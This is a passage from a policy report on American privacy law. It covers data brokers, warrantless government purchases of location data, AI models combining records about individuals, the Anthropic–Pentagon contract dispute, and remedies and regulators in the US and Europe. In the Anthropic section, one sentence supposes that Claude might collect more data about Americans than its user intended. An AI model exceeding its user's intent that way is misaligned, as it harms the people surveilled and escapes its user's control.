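Congress instead created the Privacy Protection Study Commission to study the question, and the commission reported in July 1977 with 162 recommendations. It advised against extending the Privacy Act to companies. It thought that one set of rules would fit banks, hospitals and employers badly, and that a regulator in charge of all private files would give the government too much control over the flow of information. It proposed separate laws for different kinds of records and left some matters to voluntary action.

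The commission was especially worried about government access to private files. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court had held that a bank customer has no Fourth Amendment protection for the bank's records of his account, because he gave the information to the bank voluntarily. Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, police usually don't need a warrant to obtain information a person has given a company, though they would need one to search that person's desk.

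Congress answered *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, much as the commission had recommended. A federal agency that wants someone's bank records generally needs her consent, a warrant, a subpoena or a formal written request, and usually has to notify her so that she can object. President Jimmy Carter proposed further bills based on the commission's work, including one on medical records that Congress did not pass.

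Later laws often followed a particular scandal. A reporter obtained the video rental list of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, and Congress protected rental records in 1988. A stalker killed an actress after a private investigator got her address for him from motor vehicle records, and Congress restricted those records in 1994. National health privacy rules took effect only in 2003, and they bind doctors and insurers but not most phone apps. So Ruiz's clinic needs a legal reason to disclose that she visited, but an app that records her phone's location inside the clinic usually does not.

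The commission had also considered mailing lists, an early and smaller form of today's trade in personal data. It advised against a law requiring companies to remove people from their lists on request, preferring that companies offer to do so voluntarily. Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, developed largely outside the laws written for particular industries.

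Location data shows how the trade works. A weather app asks for the phone's location. Code inside the app, or the automated auction that fills its advertising space, sends the location to other companies along with the phone's advertising ID. A broker buys this data from many apps and combines it into a file of the phone's movements. The file contains no name, but it shows the address where the phone spends most nights, and a public property record or a marketing list gives the name of whoever lives there.

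About 20 states now have general privacy laws, and a few require data brokers to register. In 2025 Elina van Kempen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked all 543 brokers then registered in California for the data they held, as state law allows. More than 40 percent never replied. Some of the others asked for more personal information first.

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents make one deletion request on a state website instead of writing to each data broker. The site opened in January 2026, and more than 150,000 people signed up in the first month. Since August, brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days, delete the data of everyone who has signed up, and keep deleting any new data they acquire about those people. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 a day. The law is the closest thing Americans have to the right the commission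 declined to recommend. But it doesn't cover a company's data on its own customers, information from public records, or files already regulated by federal credit and health laws, and it protects only Californians who know about it.

### Buying what a warrant would cover

Since 1986 federal law has generally barred phone and internet companies from giving the government their customers' records without legal process. The same law lets them give many of those records to anyone outside the government. A data broker usually falls outside the law, so it can sell an agency information that a phone company could not lawfully hand over. The apps that supply most location data often fall outside it too.

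Federal agencies have long bought personal data from brokers. GAO reported in 2006 that four agencies had spent about $30 million in a year on personal information from commercial sellers, nearly all of it for law enforcement and counterterrorism. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the IRS, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security, including its border agency, among the other buyers of location data. The purchases do not always help. IRS investigators subscribed to Venntel, a location service, in 2017 and 2018, but let the subscription lapse after it failed to find the people they were looking for.

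The government argues that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, and that an agency that buys something on the open market does neither. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not searched the shop. Federal intelligence lawyers apply the same idea to data. The law review article *End-Running Warrants* quotes their position that *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) does not require a warrant for the "purchase or use of commercially available data for intelligence purposes." The article also concludes that such purchases break no existing statute.

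*Carpenter* was the first large exception to the third-party doctrine. The Court held that police need a warrant to get a week or more of the location records phone companies collect when phones connect to their towers. People carry phones everywhere, so the records trace their whole lives, and nobody really chooses to share them. The Treasury's inspector general later doubted the tax agency's claim that it could buy location data without a warrant. In a letter quoted in Reason's *So Long as You Carry a Cellphone, the Government Can Track You*, he warned that "future courts may apply the same logic" to location data from apps.

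The Supreme Court came close to that position on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that were within 150 meters of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters and updated roughly every two minutes, an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*. Police first received an hour of data without names and narrowed the list. Google then named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

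The government argued that obtaining so little data was not a search, and that Chatrie had given the data to Google by choice. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that even a short record can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political office, and that police can pick any hour they like from a database that covers everyone. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons, and three justices dissented. The Court left a lower court to decide whether this unusual warrant was valid.

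*Chatrie* does not settle whether an agency can buy the same data. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand the information," and an agency that buys data is not demanding it. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* explains that in both cases the government had compelled companies to hand over records. An agency with a broker's subscription can still draw a circle around a protest on a map and look up the phones inside it, and it may need only budget approval to do so.

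The two cases are better read against the government, at least on purchases of location data. The Court based the right on what phone users can expect, which does not depend on whether a company is ordered to hand over the data or sells it. Kagan also refused to treat ordinary phone use as sharing information "which then can be freely passed on to the government." Rahbar (2022) had argued in *Laundering Data* that such purchases violate *Carpenter*, and *Chatrie* makes that argument stronger. The argument is much weaker for a list of magazine subscribers, which reveals less and which people have long known companies sell. A ruling may take years, because a person cannot sue until she learns that an agency bought her data.

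### The intelligence agencies' own view

In January 2022, a panel of senior advisers gave the Director of National Intelligence a report on commercially available information. Her office declassified the report in June 2023. The panel found that agencies could now buy the kind of information about nearly everyone that they could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a reason. It observed that the government could never have forced people to carry tracking devices and log their friendships, but that phones and social media had produced much the same records.

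They also thought the data was valuable for intelligence and did not recommend giving it up. They wanted agencies to find out what data they were buying, since nobody had a full list, and to adopt stricter rules for sensitive data. The director's office issued principles in 2024. A year later, The Intercept reported that the office was planning a single online marketplace where intelligence agencies could buy and share such data. This would make the data much easier to buy and the purchases easier to track.

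The main bill on the subject, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would forbid law enforcement and intelligence agencies to buy from brokers any data they would need a court order to demand. Twenty senators introduced it in 2021. The House passed a version by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill because it would have denied American investigators useful data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. Congress dealt with part of that objection the same month by barring brokers from selling sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it put no similar limit on sales to American agencies.

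Reformers tried again in 2026 to limit government purchases of personal data, this time through the renewal of Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Common Dreams lists Democrats Dick Durbin and Ron Wyden and Republicans Mike Lee and Rand Paul among the senators pressing for limits. Congress did not reach an agreement before the June deadline, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). No limit on purchases appears to have become law since then. Goitein still called reform of the wider law "overdue" that October in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (2026).

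Trahan's office proposes a different approach, modeled on the government's program for vetting cloud computing services for all its agencies. Officials would have to authorize a commercial data product before agencies could use it. That would show the public what agencies buy and might keep out the least accurate products. But approval is no substitute for a warrant, because nobody would have to justify looking up a particular person.

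### When a model can read all of it

Agencies have always been able to combine purchased, public and official information, but the work involved once forced officials to choose whom to watch. Language models can now do that work cheaply. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to write a page about one person from a location file, social media posts and government records. A million pages would take 1,000 analysts a year, which is about the number of plainclothes agents Christopher Pyle said the Army had watching civilians in the 1960s. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a page, a language model could write them all for $500,000.

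A model can also combine sources to infer things that none of them contains alone. The broker's file shows that a phone is at Ruiz's address overnight and was near the courthouse during a protest. A friend's public post mentions who was going. The benefits file has her diagnosis and her caseworker's name. From all three, a model can infer that a woman with a chronic illness and a grievance against the office probably attended the protest. That inference can be wrong, since the phone may belong to her sister. If the model made a mistake like that on 2 percent of a million people's pages, 20,000 people would have a false page.

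American law mostly regulates how an agency obtains each piece of personal data. An agency can buy location data, read public posts, and perhaps obtain benefits records under the Privacy Act's exception for "routine uses." Few rules restrict combining them. The Act's ban on recording First Amendment activity could, but it has an exception for authorized law enforcement work. The Act's other duties may not apply to the purchased data if an AI model searches it on the broker's computers and the agency never keeps a copy. The foreword to the report from Trahan's office complains that immigration authorities already combine facial recognition and social media scanning with data from tax, Social Security and health agencies.

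Palantir, a data analysis company, sells much of the software for such work. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the administration was relying on Palantir to connect data across agencies, and Trahan accused the administration of letting the company build dossiers on Americans. Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million in 2025 for a system to track and manage deportations. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool, which draws partly on health department data, shows immigration officers possible targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to be at a given address.

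Palantir denied that it was building a master database. It said that it does not collect or sell personal data, that each agency controls its own data, and that the software can restrict who opens a record and log what they do. These are real differences from a data broker, and good access logs would have helped Judge Cote in the personnel records case. But Palantir's controls, like Edgar Dunn's 1966 distinction between statistics and intelligence, protect people only as long as the agency in charge wants them to.

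### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies an AI model can refuse to let an agency use it for some purposes. Anthropic's contracts with the Department of Defense did this from the start. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, partly through Palantir's platform. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare.

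Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits and could not see what the department typed into the model. The department had not treated the limits as a danger. It gave the company a top secret clearance while they were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

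That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them and kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address." In a public statement on February 26, 2026, he cited the government's warrantless purchase of movement and browsing records as an example of what the law allows. Claude might also collect more about Americans than its user intended.

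The department replied publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. The two sides seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance." The department considered data purchases that need no warrant lawful and therefore outside the prohibition, while Anthropic wanted the prohibition to cover them. In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that the department had offered near the end of negotiations to accept the existing terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about analyzing data acquired in bulk. This is one side's account, written in anger, but it fits the rest of the dispute.

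Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to testimony the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called the company's concerns understandable, and pointed out that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either use emergency production powers to force it to supply Claude without limits or name it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

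Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Within days, civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management had stopped using its products, and GSA had removed Claude from its USAi service.

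The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms "that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law," had wanted a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a meeting where Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it to request an exception to one of its limits. Calling a company for permission during an operation would be a serious burden, and officers understandably objected. In the memo, Michael also worried that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

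On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, just after the formal decision, to say "I think we are very close here." She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

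A second case went the other way. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that the department had excluded Claude under two laws. Companies must challenge exclusions under the second law in that court, which upheld this one 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had dissented in the SAVE case, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case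 Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because that court has reversed similar rulings for the executive before.

The judges in both cases are deciding how far the government may go in penalizing a supplier that objects. They are not deciding whether the government may use a model to analyze purchased data about Americans.

### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A few days later, after criticism from its users and staff, OpenAI announced that the two sides had added clearer terms. The contract now bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department accepts that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

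These terms give Anthropic much of what it had asked for on purchased data, which makes the department's treatment of Anthropic harder to explain as a matter of principle. Their weak point is the words "intentional" and "deliberate." An analyst who runs a model over a purchased location file to find a foreign agent will also process the movements of thousands of Americans, and could truthfully say that tracking them was not the aim.

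Other companies accepted weaker limits. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. According to that report, the contract stated that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. In March, GSA had proposed a similar "any lawful" clause for AI that civilian agencies buy, so the same issue could arise in a benefits office as well as in the Army.

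### Contracts or law

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The argument applies equally to surveillance. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can forbid a use its executives dislike could later forbid a useful one. People who approve of Anthropic's limits might object to a supplier that refused to let agencies use its technology to enforce environmental law.

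The usual reply is that a company may decide what it sells, and the government can buy from someone else. That works well while there are several good suppliers, but it also means that a supplier's limits protect people very little, because the government can go elsewhere, as Hegseth could. An agency can also download a capable model whose developer has published the weights, and run it with no supplier watching.

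Civil liberties groups make a better argument. In a brief quoted by MLex (2026), the ACLU and others told Lin that agencies "'lawfully' collect Americans' data in bulk," partly by buying it, outside any statute or court supervision. Congress has not considered and approved this practice. If it had, a supplier that blocked the practice would be overruling a public decision. Officials who rely on the phrase "all lawful uses" are treating the absence of a law as permission, so they are setting policy as much as the company is.

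Even so, a contract is a poor way to settle the matter. The public often cannot read it, the two parties can change it whenever they like, and Ruiz cannot sue if an agency breaks it, because she is not a party to it. The New Jersey researchers' contract promised confidentiality, but that did not protect them from a subpoena. Anthropic's terms were even weaker, because the company had no way to know whether the department was complying. But those terms did force a public argument that agencies and brokers had mostly avoided for 20 years.

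Until Congress acts, suppliers can make their terms more useful by publishing them and naming the data they cover, as OpenAI did with purchased records, instead of relying on a phrase like "mass surveillance" that each side can define for itself. Congress could do much better with a rule that applies no matter who supplies the model. If an agency would need a warrant to demand certain data, it should also need one to buy that data or to search for a person in data it has already bought. Agencies have been buying data for years, and a ban on new purchases alone would still let them use a model to search what they already have. The rule would not cover public posts or the government's own files, so an agency could still learn a great deal about Ruiz without a warrant, but it could no longer use purchased data to track her from home to the clinic to the protest without one.

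## Enforcement and independent oversight

A warrant rule for purchased data would not help Ana Ruiz much unless someone noticed when an agency ignored it and could make the agency stop. The Privacy Act's safeguards also depend on enforcement. Ruiz could sue, government officials could check on one another, or an independent regulator could inspect agencies and give them orders. Since 1974 the United States has relied mostly on lawsuits, with some supervision by the president's own staff, while European countries set up regulators.

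### The board Congress left out

The 1973 advisory committee considered and rejected a federal agency that would license every automated system of personal data. *Safeguards for Privacy*, a chapter of its report, explains why. A vast number and variety of organizations kept such systems, and the harm a system might do depended as much on its purpose and setting as on the computer. Licensing would be complicated and expensive and might block useful work, and the members doubted that the public would support so large an agency. They did not object to existing regulators of hospitals or insurers enforcing the rules in their own fields. They also considered an ombudsman to investigate complaints, but thought one would work best after people had gained clear rights on which to base those complaints.

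The committee preferred to make violations expensive. It knew that people seldom sued over records because they might never learn that a record had caused them trouble, and few could afford to take on a large organization when they had lost little money. It therefore wanted courts to award fixed sums and punitive damages as well as compensation for proven losses, hear class actions, order violators to stop, and make violators pay the legal fees of people who sued them and won.

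The federal board in the Senate's first bill would have gone further, but in September 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations removed the board's power to issue orders. The committee thought it had too little evidence to justify broad regulation, and that a new body should seek cooperation before becoming an adversary. It instead proposed a Privacy Protection Commission of five experts, who could inspect federal databanks, demand documents, and hold hearings on a new system before an agency built it. The senators expected agencies to heed the commission's advice because Congress might later give it enforcement powers.

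The committee also debated where to put oversight. Congress's auditor, GAO, had other work and might have trouble studying private databanks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was part of the president's staff, so nobody could guarantee its independence. The committee reluctantly chose a separate commission.

The Ford administration opposed an oversight board. Ford said that October that he did not want one "to second guess citizens and agencies," and preferred to give individuals adequate legal remedies. The December compromise left only the temporary study commission. It also dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general or any injured person ask a court to stop a violation. In 1977 the commission recommended a permanent independent body, but Congress did not create one.

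### What a person can win

The remedies that survived were weaker than Ford's words suggested. A court can order an agency to show Ruiz her record or correct it. For most other violations, she can only seek money, and she must prove that the agency's conduct was "intentional or willful", so carelessness is not enough. Trahan's office notes that some courts have also required victims of a leak to identify the official responsible, which victims can seldom do.

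The Act entitles a successful plaintiff to "actual damages," with a minimum award of $1,000. The Supreme Court narrowed both provisions. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had put the Social Security numbers of people claiming black lung benefits on hearing notices, then sent the notices to other claimants, employers and lawyers. One miner, suing under the name Buck Doe, said he was extremely worried about the consequences, but he could not show a loss. The Court ruled 6–3 that a plaintiff must prove some actual damages to collect the $1,000.

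In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act cover only financial harm. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV infection from the Federal Aviation Administration to keep his license, but disclosed it to Social Security when he applied for disability benefits. The two agencies compared their files on pilots and found him. Cooper pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued over the distress he suffered because the agencies shared his records. The Court reasoned that Congress must say so clearly when it exposes the government to lawsuits, and pointed out that Congress had never acted on the 1977 commission's advice to allow wider damages.

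Together the two rulings deny compensation for most of what people fear from a leak. Ruiz can recover her lost wages if an official deliberately shows her diagnosis to her employer and she loses her job, but if he shows it to her neighbors and her only harm is humiliation, she gets nothing, not even the $1,000.

Guaranteeing damages without proof of loss could make a large breach very expensive for the government. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that hackers had stolen files on about 22 million people. If each person had been owed $1,000, the government would have had to pay $22 billion. The lawsuit ended in 2022 with a $63 million settlement, which paid only people who had lost money or working time. But Congress could cap the total for each incident, and it already accepts fixed damages elsewhere. The tax code sets damages of at least $1,000 for each unlawful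 disclosure, without proof of loss. A judge counted roughly 42,695 violations when the tax agency sent addresses to immigration officers. At that rate they would cost about $43 million, though the government would owe nothing if officials had misread the law in good faith.

The Act's criminal penalties are weak too. Willfully disclosing a protected record, or getting one under false pretenses, is a misdemeanor with the same $5,000 maximum fine as keeping a secret system of records. Prosecutions have been very rare, and the prosecutors work for the same executive branch as the suspects. Leaking a tax return, by contrast, is a felony. In 2024 a contractor was sentenced to five years in prison for leaking the returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

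### Who may sue, and under which law

A plaintiff must also have "standing," meaning a real injury that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court tightened this requirement in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), holding that plaintiffs need a harm that resembles one American courts have traditionally recognized. TransUnion had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked 8,185 people in the lawsuit as possible matches. It had sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people sue. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the Court held 5–4 that an error nobody else had seen was not a concrete injury.

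People who sued over DOGE's access to federal records chose an old privacy claim called intrusion upon seclusion, and courts disagreed about whether it fit. A Maryland judge reasoned that if one unwanted text message can be a concrete injury, as several appeals courts have held, then opening millions of medical and financial records to people with no right to see them must be a concrete injury too. The Fourth Circuit doubted this in another case, writing that the claim protects people from "the feeling of unease when and where one should ideally be at peace" and does not cover disclosure as such.

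The Maryland judge has the better argument. The standard legal summary of this claim lists opening someone's mail and examining their bank account as examples, and a victim may not notice either at the time. The Fourth Circuit's view would leave people least protected from searches that officials don't disclose, and most database searches are of that kind.

Even with standing, the plaintiffs needed a way to stop the access, since the Privacy Act allows court orders only for seeing and correcting records. They turned to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. The Supreme Court had mentioned this possibility in *Cooper*, and it has worked in some cases. Judge Cote used the law against OPM and, Ratnam reports, in 2025 made the agency audit which DOGE staff still had access and explain how it would protect the data. The challenge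 to the SAVE citizenship system also relied on this law.

But the general law covers only final agency actions, and the plaintiffs in the Treasury payments case failed to identify one. It also applies only if the plaintiff has no other adequate remedy in court. The Fourth Circuit thought the Privacy Act's detailed list of remedies might mean that Congress wanted no others, which would leave people with only the Act's weak remedies.

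On December 3, 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a bill to let courts use the Privacy Act itself to stop unlawful data sharing, so plaintiffs would not need to rely on another law. The bill could not settle who has standing to sue, because the Supreme Court bases that requirement on the Constitution. According to her office's announcement, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), the bill would also restore regular reports to Congress and declare Congress's view that the Act should apply to the people who directed or carried out DOGE's work, whatever their employment status.

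### Supervision by the president's staff

OMB has supervised the Privacy Act for more than fifty years, but it also prepares the president's budget and promotes his plans for running the government, and privacy has seldom been its priority. A 1983 House committee report, *Who Cares About Privacy?*, concluded that OMB's interest had declined steadily since 1975.

OMB's duties can also conflict. It is supposed to keep agencies from stretching the routine use exception, but it wrote the very broad routine use they received in August 2025. *GAO Says OMB Should Give More AI Privacy Guidance* (Setty, 2026) reports that OMB had told agencies to take a "pro-innovation approach" to AI before GAO found its privacy guidance inadequate. Encouraging agencies to use AI is fine, but an office judged on how quickly they adopt it has less reason to tell them to wait.

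GAO found in 2022 that all 24 of the largest agencies had named a senior privacy official, but most of these officials had other main duties, and some had no background in information technology. An official who handles privacy alongside contracts and building management is unlikely to delay a project her boss wants. Even careful reviewers may have no power to stop a project. Homeland Security, for example, kept the new SAVE system running despite its own reviewers' objections.

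Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in their own agencies, have more freedom, but the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed 17 within days of returning to office in January 2025, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2004 to review counterterrorism programs, is the nearest thing the United States has to an independent privacy regulator. It has five members and cannot give orders, but it can examine secret programs and publish its conclusions. In 2014 it found that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis and had contributed little to stopping terrorism. Congress ended the program the following year. This is good evidence that an advisory body can influence policy, although Edward Snowden's leaks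 had already made the program public.

In January 2025 Trump fired the board's three Democrats, leaving one member, too few to conduct official business. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that the law sets six-year terms but does not expressly stop a president from dismissing members. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten that May. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee."

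A panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended his order during the appeal, and that July the full court declined to reconsider the suspension (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). The case was apparently still open in November 2026, when James warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) that the outcome could affect other agencies. So during the largest combination of federal records in decades, the board set up to oversee part of that work could barely function. Even a working board would have had no authority over most of the combining, because its authority is limited to counterterrorism and does not cover benefit fraud or voter rolls.

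### Hesse, Sweden and the German census

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in October 1970, while it was building a network of government computer centers. The law created a data protection commissioner. The state parliament elected him, and no minister could give him instructions. He could investigate and complain but not issue orders. Legislators feared that officials who controlled the data would gain power over parliament, so the law also gave parliament a right to information from the government's computers and required the commissioner to watch for such a shift in power.

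Sweden went further in 1973 with the first national data protection law, which required a permit from a new Data Inspection Board for any computerized register of people. The board was much like the licensing agency that the American committee rejected the same year, and the Americans were right about the workload. The board had to handle tens of thousands of registers, most of them harmless. In 1982 the Swedish parliament limited individual permits to the more sensitive registers, and it later dropped the licensing system but kept the regulator. The American committee had treated the case against licensing as a case against any general regulator, but Sweden's experience suggests that these are separate questions.

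Germany then gave data protection a constitutional basis. The government planned a census for April 1983 and intended to let local officials use the answers to correct their population registers. Hundreds of citizens' groups called for a boycott, and opponents challenged the census law in the Federal Constitutional Court. That December the court upheld most of the census but struck down the transfers to local registers. It ruled that people have a right to "informational self-determination," meaning that they may in principle decide who learns and uses facts about them. It also ruled that any limit on this right needs a clear law and an important public interest.

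The German judges wrote that no personal data is trivial any longer, because computers can combine any fact with others. They also accepted the argument that the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected in *Laird v. Tatum*. A person who does not know whether the state is recording her attendance at a meeting may stay home, and the German court considered this harmful to her freedom and to democracy. Because people cannot see how officials use their data, the court considered independent data protection commissioners essential. The government held a revised census in 1987.

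European Union law now requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority. Under the GDPR, an authority can enter offices, demand documents, order an organization to stop using data, and fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A person in Germany can file a complaint with the authority without hiring a lawyer or proving that they lost money.

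### How regulators have handled AI companies

European data protection authorities have had the most effect when they interrupted a product or its training. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to training. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts at the request of Ireland's authority. It began almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the Irish authority took X to court over the training of its chatbot, Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of the European posts in dispute, and it later made the commitment permanent.

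These were real changes, though modest ones. Each company went on training models on personal data. Fines have achieved less:

| Company | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | €20 million each from Italy, Greece and France, 2022 | No known payment; France added €5.2 million for disobeying its order |
| Clearview AI | £7.5 million from Britain, 2022 | A tribunal overturned it in 2023; a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025 |
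| Clearview AI | €30.5 million from the Netherlands, 2024 | No known payment |
| OpenAI | €15 million from Italy, 2024 | A court in Rome suspended it in 2025 and annulled it in 2026 |

Clearview is an American company that collected billions of photographs from the web so that police could identify people by their faces. It has no office in Europe, and no property there for data protection authorities to seize, and it argues that European law does not apply to it. The authorities have had more success with its customers. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview without permission and ordered them to train their staff and, where possible, tell the people affected.

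American plaintiffs won more from Clearview than European authorities did. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans and lets people claim $1,000 or more without proving a loss. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit by the ACLU by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a 23 percent stake in the company. That stake was then worth about $52 million. Some state attorneys general objected that this tied the victims' compensation to Clearview's success. Even so, the 1973 committee's plan to rely on lawsuits looks much better where legislators also adopted the fixed damages it called for.

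Europe's regulators are also slow. A company operating across the EU normally answers to the data protection authority of the country where it has its European headquarters, which for many American companies is Ireland. In 2013 the Austrian activist Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and the resulting €1.2 billion fine came in 2023. An AI developer can train and retire several models in ten years. By 2025 the Irish authority had imposed more than €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million, largely because companies don't have to pay until the courts have decided their appeals.

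Having a regulator does not prevent abuse by the state either. For years the Dutch tax office used applicants' nationality in software that picked out childcare benefit claims for scrutiny, and it kept a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It ordered thousands of families to repay money they did not owe. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed most of the scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority confirmed that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office a total of about €6.5 million. The fines only moved money from one public account to another, and by then many families had lost their homes or jobs.

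Still, the Dutch authority could demand the tax office's files and publish what it found without first finding a plaintiff with standing. No American body could investigate the whole federal government this way and then issue orders. The European record supports having a regulator that can inspect systems and stop them early much more than it supports relying mainly on large fines.

### Orders to delete a model

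The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Since 2019, it has sometimes made such companies delete both wrongly obtained data and what they built from it. This remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, suits AI unusually well.

The clearest early case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used some customers' photos to develop face recognition software that it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and any models developed with users' photos. The FTC imposed similar terms on a weight-loss app for children in 2022. In December 2023, it barred the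 pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also ordered Rite Aid to delete the system's images and the models built from them.

Deleting a trained model avoids the hardest problem in correcting it, which is finding one person's data among the weights. It also removes the benefit of breaking the rules, which a small fine may not do. But the companies in these cases had fairly small models made for one purpose. If a developer wrongly collected a thousandth of the training data for a general model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, deleting the model would also punish millions of users. A regulator could reserve deletion for models that depend heavily on the unlawful data, and otherwise require the developer to leave that data out of its next model and block known leaks.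 If the developer has already published the weights, deleting its own copy won't remove the others.

These orders also depend on the FTC, which has lost much of its independence. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners. The FTC's authority covers companies, so it could not make the benefits office delete a model trained on Ruiz's letters.

### The Trahan plan

The plan that Trahan's office published in February 2026 would let judges order an agency to stop using data, delete it, or delete a model trained on it. People could recover damages for distress and harm to their reputations, and fines for officials could rise with the number of records involved. The plan would also protect everyone whose data the government holds, including foreigners without green cards.

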